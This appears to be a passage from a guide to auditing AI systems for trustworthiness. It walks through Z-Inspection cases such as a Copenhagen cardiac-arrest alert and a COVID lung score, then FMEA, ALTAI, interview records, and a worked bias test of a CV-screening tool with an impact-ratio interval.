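| Use-case owners | Supply information and answer questions | 2 |

Vetter and colleagues include no affected people in their example team. This is odd because they divide the team into four working groups and reserve one for affected people, so a team that copied the example would have nobody to put in that group. They do say that how to involve affected people needs more experiment.

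Vetter and colleagues recommend a team of 10 to 20 experts. A smaller team will probably lack a discipline and miss problems that discipline would have noticed. In a larger one, the experts' knowledge overlaps and they spend too much time keeping each other informed. Some overlap is useful, because doctors who treat different kinds of patient may worry about different failures, and a general practitioner may want something different from an AI system than a dermatologist does. They also advise against adding people late, which can unbalance the team, unless the team turns out to lack necessary knowledge. All this advice comes from the participants' experience of five cases, without a comparison of teams of different sizes on the same system.

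Relying on volunteers also limits what a team can do. Vetter and colleagues report that contributions varied in quality and quantity, and that they had to skip code reviews, security reviews and red-teaming because they lacked qualified people. The audit file should list these checks and anything else the audit left out.

### Independence and its price

Experts with a stake in the system may play down its faults, so the team checks for conflicts of interest before it starts. If one emerges later, the team records it and tells whoever requested the assessment. The rules are strictest for outside suppliers. After assessing a product that was already on sale, the Z-Inspection team decided that a supplier's commercial interests were too strong for its developers to take part. It now keeps suppliers off the team and asks the owners to declare that they have no conflicting ties to the supplier.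 In some cases, only the owners may talk to the supplier.

A system's owners also take part in assessing it. Vetter and colleagues describe all five assessments as self-assessments carried out jointly with the owners, but later in the same paper they call them independent third-party assessments. The experts were outsiders and the owners helped with the work, so readers need to know which group wrote what. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the account of how the system would affect people, so they recommend keeping the owners' information separate from the team's and asking the owners for precise, checkable claims.

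Keeping the supplier out also costs the team evidence, as it did in Copenhagen.

### From separate reports to one list

All the experts start from the same material. The system's owners present it in a series of workshops and answer questions, and the team writes a summary that everyone can annotate. The experts then split into smaller groups. Originally, a mixed sub-team described the problems, but as the teams grew, people worked better in groups that shared a background, with radiologists in one group and machine-learning specialists in another, for example.

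Each group writes a preliminary report without consulting the others. This lets the groups work at the same time and keeps one confident speaker from swaying everybody. The experts describe each problem, or *issue*, in their own words (the "open vocabulary" in Z-Inspection). The groups then exchange reports, comment on them, and revise their own.

In the next step, the *mapping*, each group assigns its issues to the requirements in the guidelines, the "closed vocabulary". In one case, the experts wrote that it was hard to connect an input image with the severity score the system gave it, and they filed this under transparency, human oversight and technical robustness. Vetter and colleagues tried several levels of detail for this step. They settled on the seven requirements because the guidelines' four general principles were too coarse and the many sub-requirements gave people too much choice.

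Finally, a group called the *mappers*, with members from every working group, looks for overlapping issues and merges them into one list by consensus. The mappers can do this by hand when there are fewer than about ten issues.

The experts also label conflicts between values. A *true dilemma* would arise in any system built for the same problem, a *dilemma in practice* comes from the features of this particular system, and a *false dilemma* has a known technical solution. The label affects the advice, so owners facing a true dilemma should choose a trade-off and explain it openly, while those facing a dilemma in practice might need more data or further validation.

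### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest case

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without resuscitation. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest over the phone can tell the caller how to do chest compressions, but dispatchers on Copenhagen's 112 emergency line were missing about a quarter of these cases. They get little practice, since cardiac arrests make up about 1% of calls and each dispatcher handles only 10 to 20 a year. The city's emergency medical service therefore had a start-up build a system that transcribes calls as they happen, looks for patterns in the questions and answers, and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a likely arrest. The dispatcher can ignore the alert. The service began using the system in autumn 2020. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues assessed it with Z-Inspection in *On Assessing Trustworthy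 AI in Healthcare* (2021).

The evidence was mixed. The service had first run the system on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. The system recognised more of the arrests than the dispatchers had, and did so faster, in a median of 44 seconds compared with 54. It also raised more false alarms, as only 21% of its alerts were correct, compared with 33% for the dispatchers. In a later randomised trial on 5,242 calls, the system again recognised more arrests than dispatchers working alone, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more than those who didn't.

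About 30 people took part in the assessment, with backgrounds in computer science, ethics, law, social science and medicine. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same people, gives the attendance at four recorded workshops as 23, 29, 23 and 8. Two of the people who had initiated the system attended and co-wrote both papers. The start-up did not take part, and because the team had no confidentiality agreement with it, the experts never saw the details of the model. They could not retrain or test it themselves. They did get an anonymised dataset from the trial, with which they re-performed the trial's analysis and confirmed the published results.

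The experts split into four working groups: ethics; law and healthcare; healthcare; and machine learning. The groups were less independent than the description suggests, because everyone had already discussed the system and started mapping questions to the guidelines in general meetings. Each group chose its own way of reaching agreement, but Zicari and colleagues describe only one in detail. In a subgroup on ethics and law, four people held two or three calls, and two volunteers rewrote the issues so that they didn't overlap. Ending the discussion was harder than finding issues, so the organisers made everyone condense their thoughts into a short form. The organisers admit that some ethical nuance was lost.

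A consensus workshop then merged the groups' results into ten issues:

| Issue | Where the team filed it |
|---|---|
| Unclear whether the alert advises or controls the dispatcher | Human agency and oversight |
| Who can see callers' and patients' personal data | Privacy and data governance |
| Whose consent the trial needed | "Fundamental rights", which is not one of the seven requirements |
| Too few languages, accents and voice patterns in the training data | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
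| Harm from false alarms, which tie up ambulances | Technical robustness and safety |
| No way to tell what triggered an alert | Transparency |
| Possible cyberattacks | Technical robustness and safety |
| No clear benefit, given the trial's result | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Trials without a diverse group of patients or dispatchers | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Unclear whether the system is a medical device, and whether anyone had properly assessed its safety | Technical robustness and safety |

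The team also listed nine conflicts between values and labelled eight of them true dilemmas. Its preliminary advice included making the alerts easier to understand, either rebalancing the training data or warning dispatchers when not to rely on the system, involving patients and callers, and asking the authorities whether the system needed certification as a medical device.

The team published these issues before it had verified the requirements, so they are concerns that experts considered worth investigating rather than findings in the strict sense. Some depend on the experts' own position. For example, the team couldn't see inside the model, partly because it had kept the supplier at a distance. That is a limit of the audit, whereas the dispatchers' inability to see why an alert appeared is a property of the system. Zicari and colleagues discuss both under lack of explainability, and a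 second team with better access would need to separate them.

The most serious disagreement was about whether a dispatcher should be free to ignore an alert. If the system catches more cardiac arrests than people do, letting dispatchers overrule it will probably lead to more deaths. But obliging them to obey it would take the decision away from trained professionals and, because about four in five alerts are false, send ambulances to people who did not need them. The team also disagreed about whether a training set weighted towards older men was biased, given that older men have the most cardiac arrests. Competing explanations for the trial's disappointing result were that dispatchers distrusted the alerts, had grown tired of false ones, or did not notice them. Zicari and colleagues set out these positions but do not record who held them.

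In July 2021 the team recommended adding a method that explains alerts by showing which features of a call led to them. Seven months later, Amann and colleagues examined such explanations more closely and found good arguments for and against them. An explanation could help a dispatcher judge an alert, but the usual methods only approximate the model and may misrepresent it. In experiments, a more transparent model had also sometimes made it harder for users to spot mistakes. Amann and colleagues were less certain than the 2021 recommendation had sounded, and concluded that the value of explanations depends on factors including the users, the setting and how well the system has been validated.

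The published list also has gaps that readers can't explain. It has no entries under accountability, although the paper discusses at length who would be liable for a death. De-skilling and alert fatigue each get a section in the paper but no entry in the list. The mappers may have folded them into other issues or decided that they mattered less. According to the entry on alerts, dispatchers had no part in designing the system, but an earlier passage describes several workshops in which they helped design the alert. Both statements could be true if "the system" means only the model, but nobody can check this without knowing which group wrote the entry and what it had read.

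### Fifty-eight issues about a lung score

In the next case, there was too much merging to do by hand. During the first wave of COVID-19, researchers in Brescia, Italy, developed a system that rates lung damage from chest X-rays. It divides the lungs into six regions and scores each from 0 (no damage) to 3 (severe damage). Radiologists can use the scores as a second opinion. The city's main public hospital has used the system experimentally since December 2020. Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19*, assessed it after it had come into use and also asked what "trustworthy" should mean in a pandemic. OECD's *Assessing Trustworthy AI in times of COVID-19* (2023), an entry on the case in a catalogue of AI tools, warns that Z-Inspection is meant to identify possible ethical issues, not to give a final verdict.

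The assessment involved 51 experts in six groups, and they described 58 issues. Vetter, Tithi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Sentence Embeddings and Semantic Similarity for Seeking Consensus*, give the breakdown:

| Working group | Members | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 21 | 23 |
| Healthcare | 15 | 9 |
| Social | 5 | 9 |
| Ethics and healthcare | 4 | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 | 4 |
| Radiologists | 3 | 5 |

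The five people in the social group raised as many issues as the 15 in the healthcare group. The number of issues in an area depends on who took part and how finely they divided their concerns, so it is a poor guide to how serious the area's problems are.

The mappers first tried to bring similar issues together by sorting all 58 by requirement, but this didn't work because different groups had filed similar issues under very different requirements. The groups also used different words for the same thing, and participants said no single person could keep track of everyone's work.

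Vetter, Tithi and colleagues therefore used a language model to convert the title and description of each issue into a list of 768 numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two issues with lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between the lists, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The team then tried two ways of grouping the issues. One compressed each list to two numbers and looked for clusters, which took some tuning and gave 12 groups. The other linked each issue to the one most similar to it and treated every connected set as a group, which needed no tuning and gave 11.

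The two results overlapped a good deal, but clustering put four issues about involving stakeholders in one group and three about benefits to patients in another, while the linking method produced a single group of nine on both subjects. Both methods also made mistakes. One expert had written that giving others access to the system would improve transparency, and another that access by people outside medicine was a data safety concern. The software grouped these nearly opposite views because they shared so many words. It also grouped every issue that contained the word "score". Language models have since improved a great deal, and a current one would probably avoid these errors, but people would still have to decide whether patient involvement and patient benefit are one issue or two.

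The team used only the linked groups and treated them as a starting point. People moved issues between groups and decided by discussion what belonged together. Vetter, Tithi and colleagues judged the groupings themselves and had no second case to test them on, so the evidence that the software helped is mainly the participants' opinion.

### What a second team could follow

Separate reports help reproducibility because each one records what a discipline thought before the others had commented. A later reader can see that the lawyers and the engineers disagreed, or that only the radiologists noticed a problem. Disagreements can also help the auditee. In an earlier assessment of a skin cancer detection tool, two experts held defensible but opposing views, and the open discussion led the owners to rethink the tool's main purpose.

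Mapping and merging are harder to reproduce. Vetter, Amann and colleagues acknowledge that the way an issue is mapped "strongly depends on the background of the person performing the mapping". They count this as a strength, since people from different fields see different sides of a problem. That is fair if the aim is to find as many problems as possible. But a hospital that reads that its system has three robustness problems and no accountability problems will reasonably take this as a statement about the system, even though different mappers might have counted one robustness problem and two accountability problems.

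The same thing could happen with the CV tool. Suppose that engineers, lawyers and recruiters examine it separately, and each group notices something about breaks in employment. A merging record might look like this:

| Original issue | Filed under | What the mappers did | Reason and objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers 4: scores fall when there is a gap between two jobs | Technical robustness | Merged into final issue 1 | Same behaviour as recruiters 1 |
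| Recruiters 1: the tool undervalues people returning to work | Societal well-being | Merged into final issue 1 | Same behaviour as engineers 4 |
| Lawyers 2: mothers could claim indirect discrimination | Fairness | Merged into final issue 1 | One lawyer objected: the claim needs its own remedy |
| Engineers 7: low scores come with no reason | Transparency | Dropped | The employer showed that the latest version gives reasons |

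With this table, a reader can trace what happened to each original issue. If a second team sided with the lawyer and reported two issues where the first team reported one, anyone comparing the reports would see that the teams agreed about the tool but counted the issues differently. If the employer had been wrong about the latest version, the last row would show which issue to reopen.

The team should keep other records with the table. At the handover from the workshops to the working groups, it should list which documents, versions and answers each group received, because a group that never saw the trial results can't be expected to comment on them. It should save dated copies of the preliminary reports before anyone exchanges comments. When the reports are merged, it should record who attended and from which discipline, how they reached agreement, and which objections remained. If they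 used software, the team should keep its version, its settings, and both the original and corrected output. Vetter, Tithi and colleagues published their code, so someone with the 58 descriptions could regenerate the groupings, but they would need notes to find out why the experts changed them.

These records would also make it fairly easy to test the merged list. New mappers could merge the original 58 issues again without access to the hospital, the patients or the model. If they produced much the same list, readers could be more confident that it did not just reflect the first group's habits. Otherwise, the team could publish the list with a warning about which groupings were doubtful. Measuring the agreement between the two groups takes some statistics, but even a simple comparison would be informative.

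A team that recruits its own experts and starts again from the workshops is attempting a replication. The result is more fairly judged by whether both teams identify the most serious problems, such as the Copenhagen system's weakness with callers who don't speak Danish, and whether they would give the owners similar advice. The second team can't reasonably be expected to find the same ten issues in the same categories.

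### Other ways to divide the work

Smaller audits can avoid much of the merging. In 2022, *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* tested a questionnaire on three medical AI tools. Two assessors, one an expert in machine learning and the other in epidemiology, scored the developers' answers to 67 questions on transparency. An answer got 1 point if it gave all the requested information, 0.5 if it gave part of it, and 0 otherwise, including when the developer answered "unknown" or "not able to disclose". Another pair of assessors could repeat this far more easily than a consensus workshop. But like other fixed tests, a questionnaire can miss problems it doesn't ask about, and a developer could score well by openly describing a poor system.

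Alternatively, one auditor can stay in charge and consult an outside expert on a particular point. Financial auditors do this when, for example, they ask an actuary to check a company's pension liabilities. Under international auditing standards, the auditor must evaluate the expert's competence, objectivity and work, and remains solely responsible for the opinion. This makes it clearer who decided than a consensus does. However, the expert answers only what the auditor asks. An auditor who doesn't know that background noise can resemble the gasps of a dying patient will not ask an emergency doctor about it. For a second team to follow the work, the file would need to include the question, the material the expert received, the full answer, and any part of it that the auditor did not accept.

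Specialists can also work side by side. Davis and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal in which a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours together reading every case the AI got wrong. They would probably understand the errors better than either could alone, but unless each writes down their own view before the discussion, nobody can later tell whether they agreed from the start or one persuaded the other. Another of the reviewed procedures divides the work by layer into separate audits of the model, the application built on it and the company's governance.

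Audit work is often shared, but few publications explain how to organise it. Of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 38 describe joint audits in which several roles share the oversight, with an average of three auditor roles per document. They usually leave implicit who leads the audit and who answers for its result. Only four of the 58 documents (6.9%) provide task lists or sets of requirements that specify the roles and resources an audit needs. Some of the other teams may have had such lists without publishing them, but anyone trying to repeat their audits would have to work out the division of labour themselves. Practice also varies on whether suppliers take part. Z-Inspection excludes them, but in about a quarter of the documents outside vendors help with the audit, mainly by supplying parts of the audit trail that nobody else has.

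## Workshops, interviews and questionnaires

Auditors can run 8,000 CVs through a screening tool without speaking to anyone, but they have to ask people to learn what recruiters do with the scores or why the cut-off is 60. People forget, guess, and sometimes protect their employer. A second team can still use their answers if the record shows who answered each question and what other evidence supports the answer.

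### Building a scenario in a workshop

In workshops such as those used in Z-Inspection, a system's owners answer experts' questions. The workshops should produce a scenario, which is a written account of what the system is for, who uses it, whom it affects, where it fits into a process, how it works and what setting it is used in. The setting matters because it can determine whether a given behaviour is harmless or dangerous. A score that nobody can explain may cause no problems in a research laboratory, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient could easily misread it.

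In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) used Z-Inspection to assess XPRS, a tool from Seoul National University for explaining polygenic risk scores. Such a score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate someone's inherited risk of a disease, in this case type 2 diabetes. XPRS charts how much each gene and variant contributed to the score. Its developers hope that doctors will use the charts to explain a patient's risk and to recommend closer monitoring or lifestyle changes.

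The template for writing up the meetings has 11 headings. Here are seven of them, filled in from the published description:

| Heading | What the team asks | The diabetes tool |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What is the system for? | Showing which genes and variants drive a person's risk score |
| Actors | Who built it, who uses it, whom does it affect, who is responsible? | University researchers; doctors; patients |
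| Expectations | What benefits does each group expect? | Better conversations between doctors and patients |
| Concerns | What does each group worry about? | Someone may take a probability for a diagnosis |
| Interaction | How do people use it, and what control do they keep? | Doctors read and explain the charts, at an undefined point in the patient's care |
| Technology | How does it work? | Shapley values, a method of dividing a prediction among its inputs |
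| Field tests | Has anyone tried it in practice? | Validated on separate genetic data, but not tried in consultations |

The other four headings cover the context of use, the legal framework, earlier ethical approval and intellectual property. The intellectual property entry helps a second team because it should state what the auditors could not examine and whether they could review the code.

The main problem was that nobody had specified who would use the score, when, or for which decision. This became clear when the medical experts tried to describe the interaction. The developers had also relied on Korean and Japanese data, so the experts wanted a warning whenever a patient's data fell outside that range. The technical experts judged the tool not yet ready for clinical use.

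A workshop can easily produce a plausible story instead of an accurate description, especially when nobody uses the system yet. The people who could correct it may also be absent. The template has a place for patients' worries, but the published lists of participants include no patient representative.

Beuthan and colleagues published a log with the dates and places of the meetings and, for the early ones, each participant's field. This is more than most audits offer, but the log stops in June 2025, after one meeting of the ethics and law group, and leaves out the medical group's meetings. That group first met with the developers and later held "assessment-only" meetings. Its list of members includes the two researchers who published XPRS, so without a line on who attended each meeting, readers can't tell whether the developers were also at the later ones.

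### Failure mode and effects analysis

A scenario describes how a system should work. Auditors can go through its steps again in a failure mode and effects analysis, which SMACTR uses to decide what to test. People who know the process list the possible failures and usually score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (10 means it would probably go unnoticed). The product of the three scores is the *risk priority number*, which determines which failures to deal with first.

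Suppose the auditors of the CV tool do this with two engineers and a recruiter:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marks down applicants with a career break | 7 | 9 | 8 | 504 |
| Tool returns no score | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Career breaks again, once a recruiter reads a monthly sample of rejected CVs | 7 | 9 | 3 | 189 |

Marking down CVs for career breaks scores badly on detection because recruiters never see the CVs that the tool rejects. Having a recruiter check a monthly sample cuts the product of the scores by more than half, although the tool still marks down just as many people. The check helps those people only if someone acts on what the recruiter finds.

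The product looks more exact than it is. A colleague who gave career breaks 5, 7 and 6, two points lower on each scale, would get 210 instead of 504. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object to multiplying the scores. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets the same 192 as one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8, even though the second does far more harm when it happens. Raising both severities by one point changes the products to 256 and 216, so the milder failure now ranks higher.

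Ranking failures by the product of their three scores can put a less severe failure above a more severe one. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a British study of lung radiotherapy, coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily had a product of 400 and a severity of 5, while overriding a failed dose check had a product of 360 and a severity of 9. The study also ranked failures by severity first, which reverses that order. Auditors should therefore keep all three scores, not just the product.

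They should also keep the scores each person gave before the discussion. In the British study, individual scores for half of the 34 original failures differed by more than five points on at least one scale, and the group then agreed on final values. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored separately, but the team did not formally record their differences before settling them, so a second team can't tell how much the scores differed.

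Two teams may not list the same failures. In 2009, two groups from the same English hospital trust analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. Each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl and colleagues later compared the lists with 22 incidents that hospital staff had reported. Nine were of kinds that neither group had listed, and seven of these were missed doses. This is a rough check because staff don't report every incident, but it suggests that a team should read complaints and incident reports before trying to imagine failures itself.

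*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists possible sources of failure in AI systems: data, models, connected tools, human and organisational processes, attackers and governance. AI agents can also fail when planning or acting, and groups of agents can fail when communicating with one another. Language models can draft a failure mode and effects analysis quickly, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reported that the models available at the time scored failures inconsistently and needed people to check their work. The method also takes more staff time than organisations tend to expect. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a trial in children's hospital care, staff completed 8 of 19 proposed analyses, and lack of time stopped 7 of the others.

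### Interviews

Interviews are useful for finding out how people made decisions, which documents often leave out. Raji and colleagues recommend semi-structured interviews with a range of people close to the development work. In these, the auditor prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. The interviewer should listen for what the team's measurements leave out and for the values behind them. Whether it is worse to reject a good applicant or forward a bad one, for example, depends on the team's values and can't be settled by measuring accuracy. An engineer might also explain that the team chose 60 as the cut-off because it gave recruiters about as many CVs as they could read, in which case the cut-off would reflect the recruiters' workload more than the applicants' suitability.

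The wording of a question affects how easily auditors can check the answer. "Do you retest the tool after every update?" will probably get a yes, while "What happened after the last update?" should get a date, a name and perhaps a test report. For checklists, Raji and colleagues similarly recommend asking engineers to describe how they assess ethical risk.

Common problems with interviews are that the auditee offers only managers, or that a manager sits in while an engineer answers. People may also describe the official procedure instead of what they actually did. It helps to ask several people the same few core questions separately, in the same words, before following up.

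If a second team interviews the same person, they will have already heard the questions and may have prepared. The second team can instead assess the first team's transcript, then ask someone else in the same role the core questions.

### ALTAI, a questionnaire for self-assessment

Questionnaires are easier to repeat. One of the best known is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) by AI HLEG, the expert group that also wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. The list turns the guidelines' seven requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. The group tested an earlier version through public questionnaires and 50 in-depth interviews with companies.

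AI HLEG suggests that a mixed team fill in its questionnaire. Its examples of team members include developers, data scientists, buyers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers, but not people affected by the system, although several questions are about whether the organisation consulted them. On fairness, the team must answer questions such as "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" A team could truthfully answer yes after spending either five minutes or a month on this.

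Some questions don't apply to every system. Vetter and colleagues found that much of the part on technical robustness concerned cyberattacks, but the devices they assessed were not connected to the internet. The questions on accessibility were less relevant because the users were small, uniform groups of specialists. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, tried ALTAI on a driver-assistance system under development. They found most of it applicable but could disregard parts of the sections on human agency and transparency. They asked for versions suited to different industries and stages of development, and for fewer repeated questions.

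A team can easily skip too many questions, though. ALTAI's list of attacks includes manipulation of the training data, which can happen long before anyone installs the system on an offline device. Accessibility questions can also apply to a system used only by specialists, since a specialist can be colour-blind. Each "not applicable" answer therefore needs a reason that a second team can challenge.

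A more serious weakness is that nobody checks the answers. Vetter and colleagues point out that ALTAI does not validate claims, and AI HLEG itself declines to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the requirements. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the criticism that ALTAI lacks a criterion for judging the answers. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes how the developers of AgeX, a tool that estimates people's age from dental X-rays, scored it with ALTAI. Human agency and oversight scored lowest, at 3.66, so the developers added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy. The questionnaire does not measure whether the disclaimer changed how anyone uses the tool.

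Vetter and colleagues still consider ALTAI a good starting point for deciding what to examine, which seems right. Auditors can treat the completed list as a set of statements to check.

### A checklist for data protection

In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell (2023) groups questions under articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and tells the inspector to look for evidence on each group. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned the checklist, but it does not necessarily reflect the Board's position.

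The auditor first collects basic facts about the system and records which documents exist, such as an impact assessment, data-sharing agreements and ethics approval. For each document, the auditor adds a link or the author and date, or notes why it is unavailable. The auditor can then draft a map of how the model fits into the wider system and the decisions people make with it, for the developers to complete and confirm. Next, the auditor asks more detailed questions. Some are easy to answer from documents, such as "Is a Data Protection Officer appointed? If not, why?" Others include whether every recorded version lists the settings used in training, and whether the organisation has defined contexts in which people should not use the system.

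Some of the checklist's questions are too broad for a reliable yes or no. One is whether the documentation covers the verification process, the techniques, the tests, the results and the proposed actions. If a file covers only four of the five, two inspectors could answer differently. Another is whether someone has verified that the training data had no previous biases, which nobody could establish for every possible bias. Auditors can make the checklist more reproducible by splitting up such questions and defining what counts as a yes.

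The checklist also includes an optional *adversarial audit* to verify what the auditee has told the auditors. The auditors gather their own data on the system's effects, for example by interviewing users or creating fake profiles. Galdon Clavell highly recommends this for high-risk systems once they are in operation.

### From "the tool is fair" to something a test can refute

Much of what people say in workshops and questionnaires is too vague to check. Vetter and colleagues found it useful to organise statements as claims, arguments and evidence, following a framework published in 2014. A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, and the *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Auditors break a complicated claim into simpler ones until each can be checked.

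Here is how this might work when the vendor of the CV tool says that it is fair:

| Step | Wording | What someone could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Original statement | The tool is fair. | To whom, in which decision, and by what measure? |
| Narrower statement | The tool treats applicants equally whatever their name. | What counts as equal? Which version? |
| Claim | In the current version, with a cut-off of 60, the shares of CVs forwarded with names from list A and list B differ by at most 2 percentage points when the CVs are otherwise identical. | Very little: a test can refute this. |
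| Argument | Each pair of CVs differs only in the name, so a consistent gap must come from the name. The CVs resemble those the employer receives. | Do they? Do applicants' real names resemble those on the lists? |
| Evidence | The scores of 4,000 pairs: a gap of 3.5 points, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 4.4. | Whether the auditors ran the test correctly |

The evidence refutes the claim. A gap of 1 point would not have refuted it, but "the tool is fair" would still need further claims about career breaks, disability and the chance to appeal. A vendor may be happy to keep narrowing a statement until it is true, so the auditors should keep the original wording beside the final claim and list what they dropped.

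The same method helps with the diabetes tool, whose developers claimed that it increased understanding between patients and medical professionals. The assessors pointed out that nobody had tested this in practice. A testable version of the claim might be that patients who see the charts answer more questions about their risk correctly than patients who receive only the score. Beuthan and colleagues report plans for a structured user study of whether the explanations improve understanding, confidence and decisions.

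### When the auditee steers the account

The auditee usually knows the system best, and it can influence an audit without lying. It may choose who attends the workshop, demonstrate the use that works best, or supply a key document in the last week. The owners who shaped the account in Z-Inspection's assessments may not have had experience with their systems' wider effects. Vetter and colleagues also warn that owners may withhold information to avoid a bad result. Their process depends on the owners' good faith, and they involve owners early partly so that important evidence doesn't arrive only at the end.

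Z-Inspection recommends keeping the owner's statements separate from the auditors' own, which the auditors can do by taking notes in two columns. In the CV audit, the vendor's column might read "recruiters can overrule any score" and the auditors' column "not seen in use". If the notes say only "recruiters can overrule any score", a reader will assume that the auditors checked the claim.

The auditors then look for a second source. They could ask recruiters separately, watch one at work, read the instructions from before the audit began, or search the system's logs for overruled scores. If three recruiters say they never open a rejected CV, the vendor's statement may still be true of what the software allows, but it is misleading about how recruiters use it. The report should include both what the software allows and what the recruiters said.

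A second source for a statement needs to be independent of the first, so two engineers who learned about a retest from the same slide count as one source. If the auditors can't find a second source, they can still report the statement, as long as they attribute it to the person who made it and don't base a finding on it alone.

### What to write down

For each answer that matters to a finding, the record needs seven things. This is how they might look for one interview question in the CV audit:

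| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "What happened after the last update?" Follow-up: "Which CVs did you use?" |
| Version | Interview guide 1.2; tool version 2.1 |
| Respondent's role | Vendor's lead engineer, who joined after the tool's launch |
| Date | 4 March, by video call; vendor's lawyer present |
| Answer | The team reran the name test, and the tool passed |
| Evidence offered | Test report dated 12 February, received 6 March |
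| Corrections | 9 March: the engineer wrote that the test covered only CVs in English |

If an engineer describes a test as broader than it was and later corrects the answer, the auditors should record the correction beside the original answer, because overwriting it would hide the first description. If they translated a question, they should keep both versions, since "fair" and "bias" don't have exact equivalents in every language. For a workshop, they should also keep a list of participants and a dated copy of the scenario, because a shared online document can change after the meeting.

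If a second team asks the same question a year later and gets a different answer, it can check whether the tool, the wording or the respondent has changed before deciding that someone was wrong.

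## Technical tests and measurements

When a vendor's engineer says that the tool passed its last retest, the auditors can repeat the test only if someone wrote down how it was done. A record such as "We tested version 2.1 for sex bias" is not enough, because the auditors would also need to know which CVs the team used, how it submitted them, how it handled those that came back without a score, and how big a difference it was willing to accept.

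### A complete test specification

Suppose the auditors of the CV-screening tool now compare men with women, using real applications instead of copies that differ only in the name. A second team could repeat the test from these twelve entries:

| Entry | In this test |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | For branch-manager jobs, the tool selects women at no less than 0.80 times the rate for men |
| Model and version | CV tool 2.1, running on the supplier's language model of 14 January; the vendor hosts both |
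| Access level | Scores only, through the employer's account |
| Data and sampling | 200 men and 200 women, a random sample of last year's 5,200 applicants; sex as stated on the application form |
| Prompts | The tool's built-in instructions, which the auditors cannot see; each CV goes in as the applicant's original file |
| Tools | None: the tool cannot search the web |
| Settings | Cut-off of 60; temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.2, according to the vendor |
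| Harness version | Script 1.3; one CV per request; up to three attempts if the tool returns an error |
| Number of runs | One per CV |
| Scoring rule | A score above 60 counts as selected |
| Threshold | Fail if the whole 95% interval for the ratio is below 0.80; pass if none of it is; otherwise inconclusive |
| Exclusions | Duplicate applications, which the auditors remove before sampling; a CV without a score stays in and counts as not selected |

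The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to record a model's provider as well as its name, because different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. One may accept shorter inputs, for example, or store the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer digits to save memory. The Network also wants evaluators to note whether the model's safeguards were on, and suggests numbering the versions of a test so that readers can tell a change of design from a bug fix.

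The entry on data should also list any items the auditors used while adjusting the test. If they try out prompts on the same questions they report, they will tend to choose the prompt that happens to suit those questions, and the score will be too high. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The CV auditors aren't tuning anything, so they can report results for all 400 applications.

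Some criteria have no technical test. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (Ivanov and Penchev, 2024) describes COMPL-AI, a framework that translated the EU's AI Act into about 27 benchmarks. It lists five benchmarks for the absence of discrimination and bias but none for human agency and oversight, and its developers found the available tools inadequate for judging explainability. Auditors have to rely on documents, interviews and observation for these criteria, and should not suggest in the first entry of the specification that a benchmark covers them.

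### The impact ratio and a second sample

In the test, the tool selects 60 of the 200 men and 42 of the 200 women, so the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.21. The *impact ratio*, which New York City's bias-audit law also uses, is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70.

A different 400 applicants would have given a different ratio. To estimate how different, statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio, because ratios are lopsided: halving and doubling are equally large changes, but 0.5 is much closer to 1 than 2 is. On the log scale, the standard error is

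√(1/42 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.175.

The largest term is 1/42, so the precision depends mostly on how many women the tool selected and much less on how many applied. The natural logarithm of 0.70 is −0.357. Subtracting and adding 1.96 × 0.175 gives −0.699 and −0.015, and converting these back gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.99.

That interval contains 0.80, so the test is inconclusive under the rule in the specification. An auditor who looked only at the 0.70 would have failed the tool.

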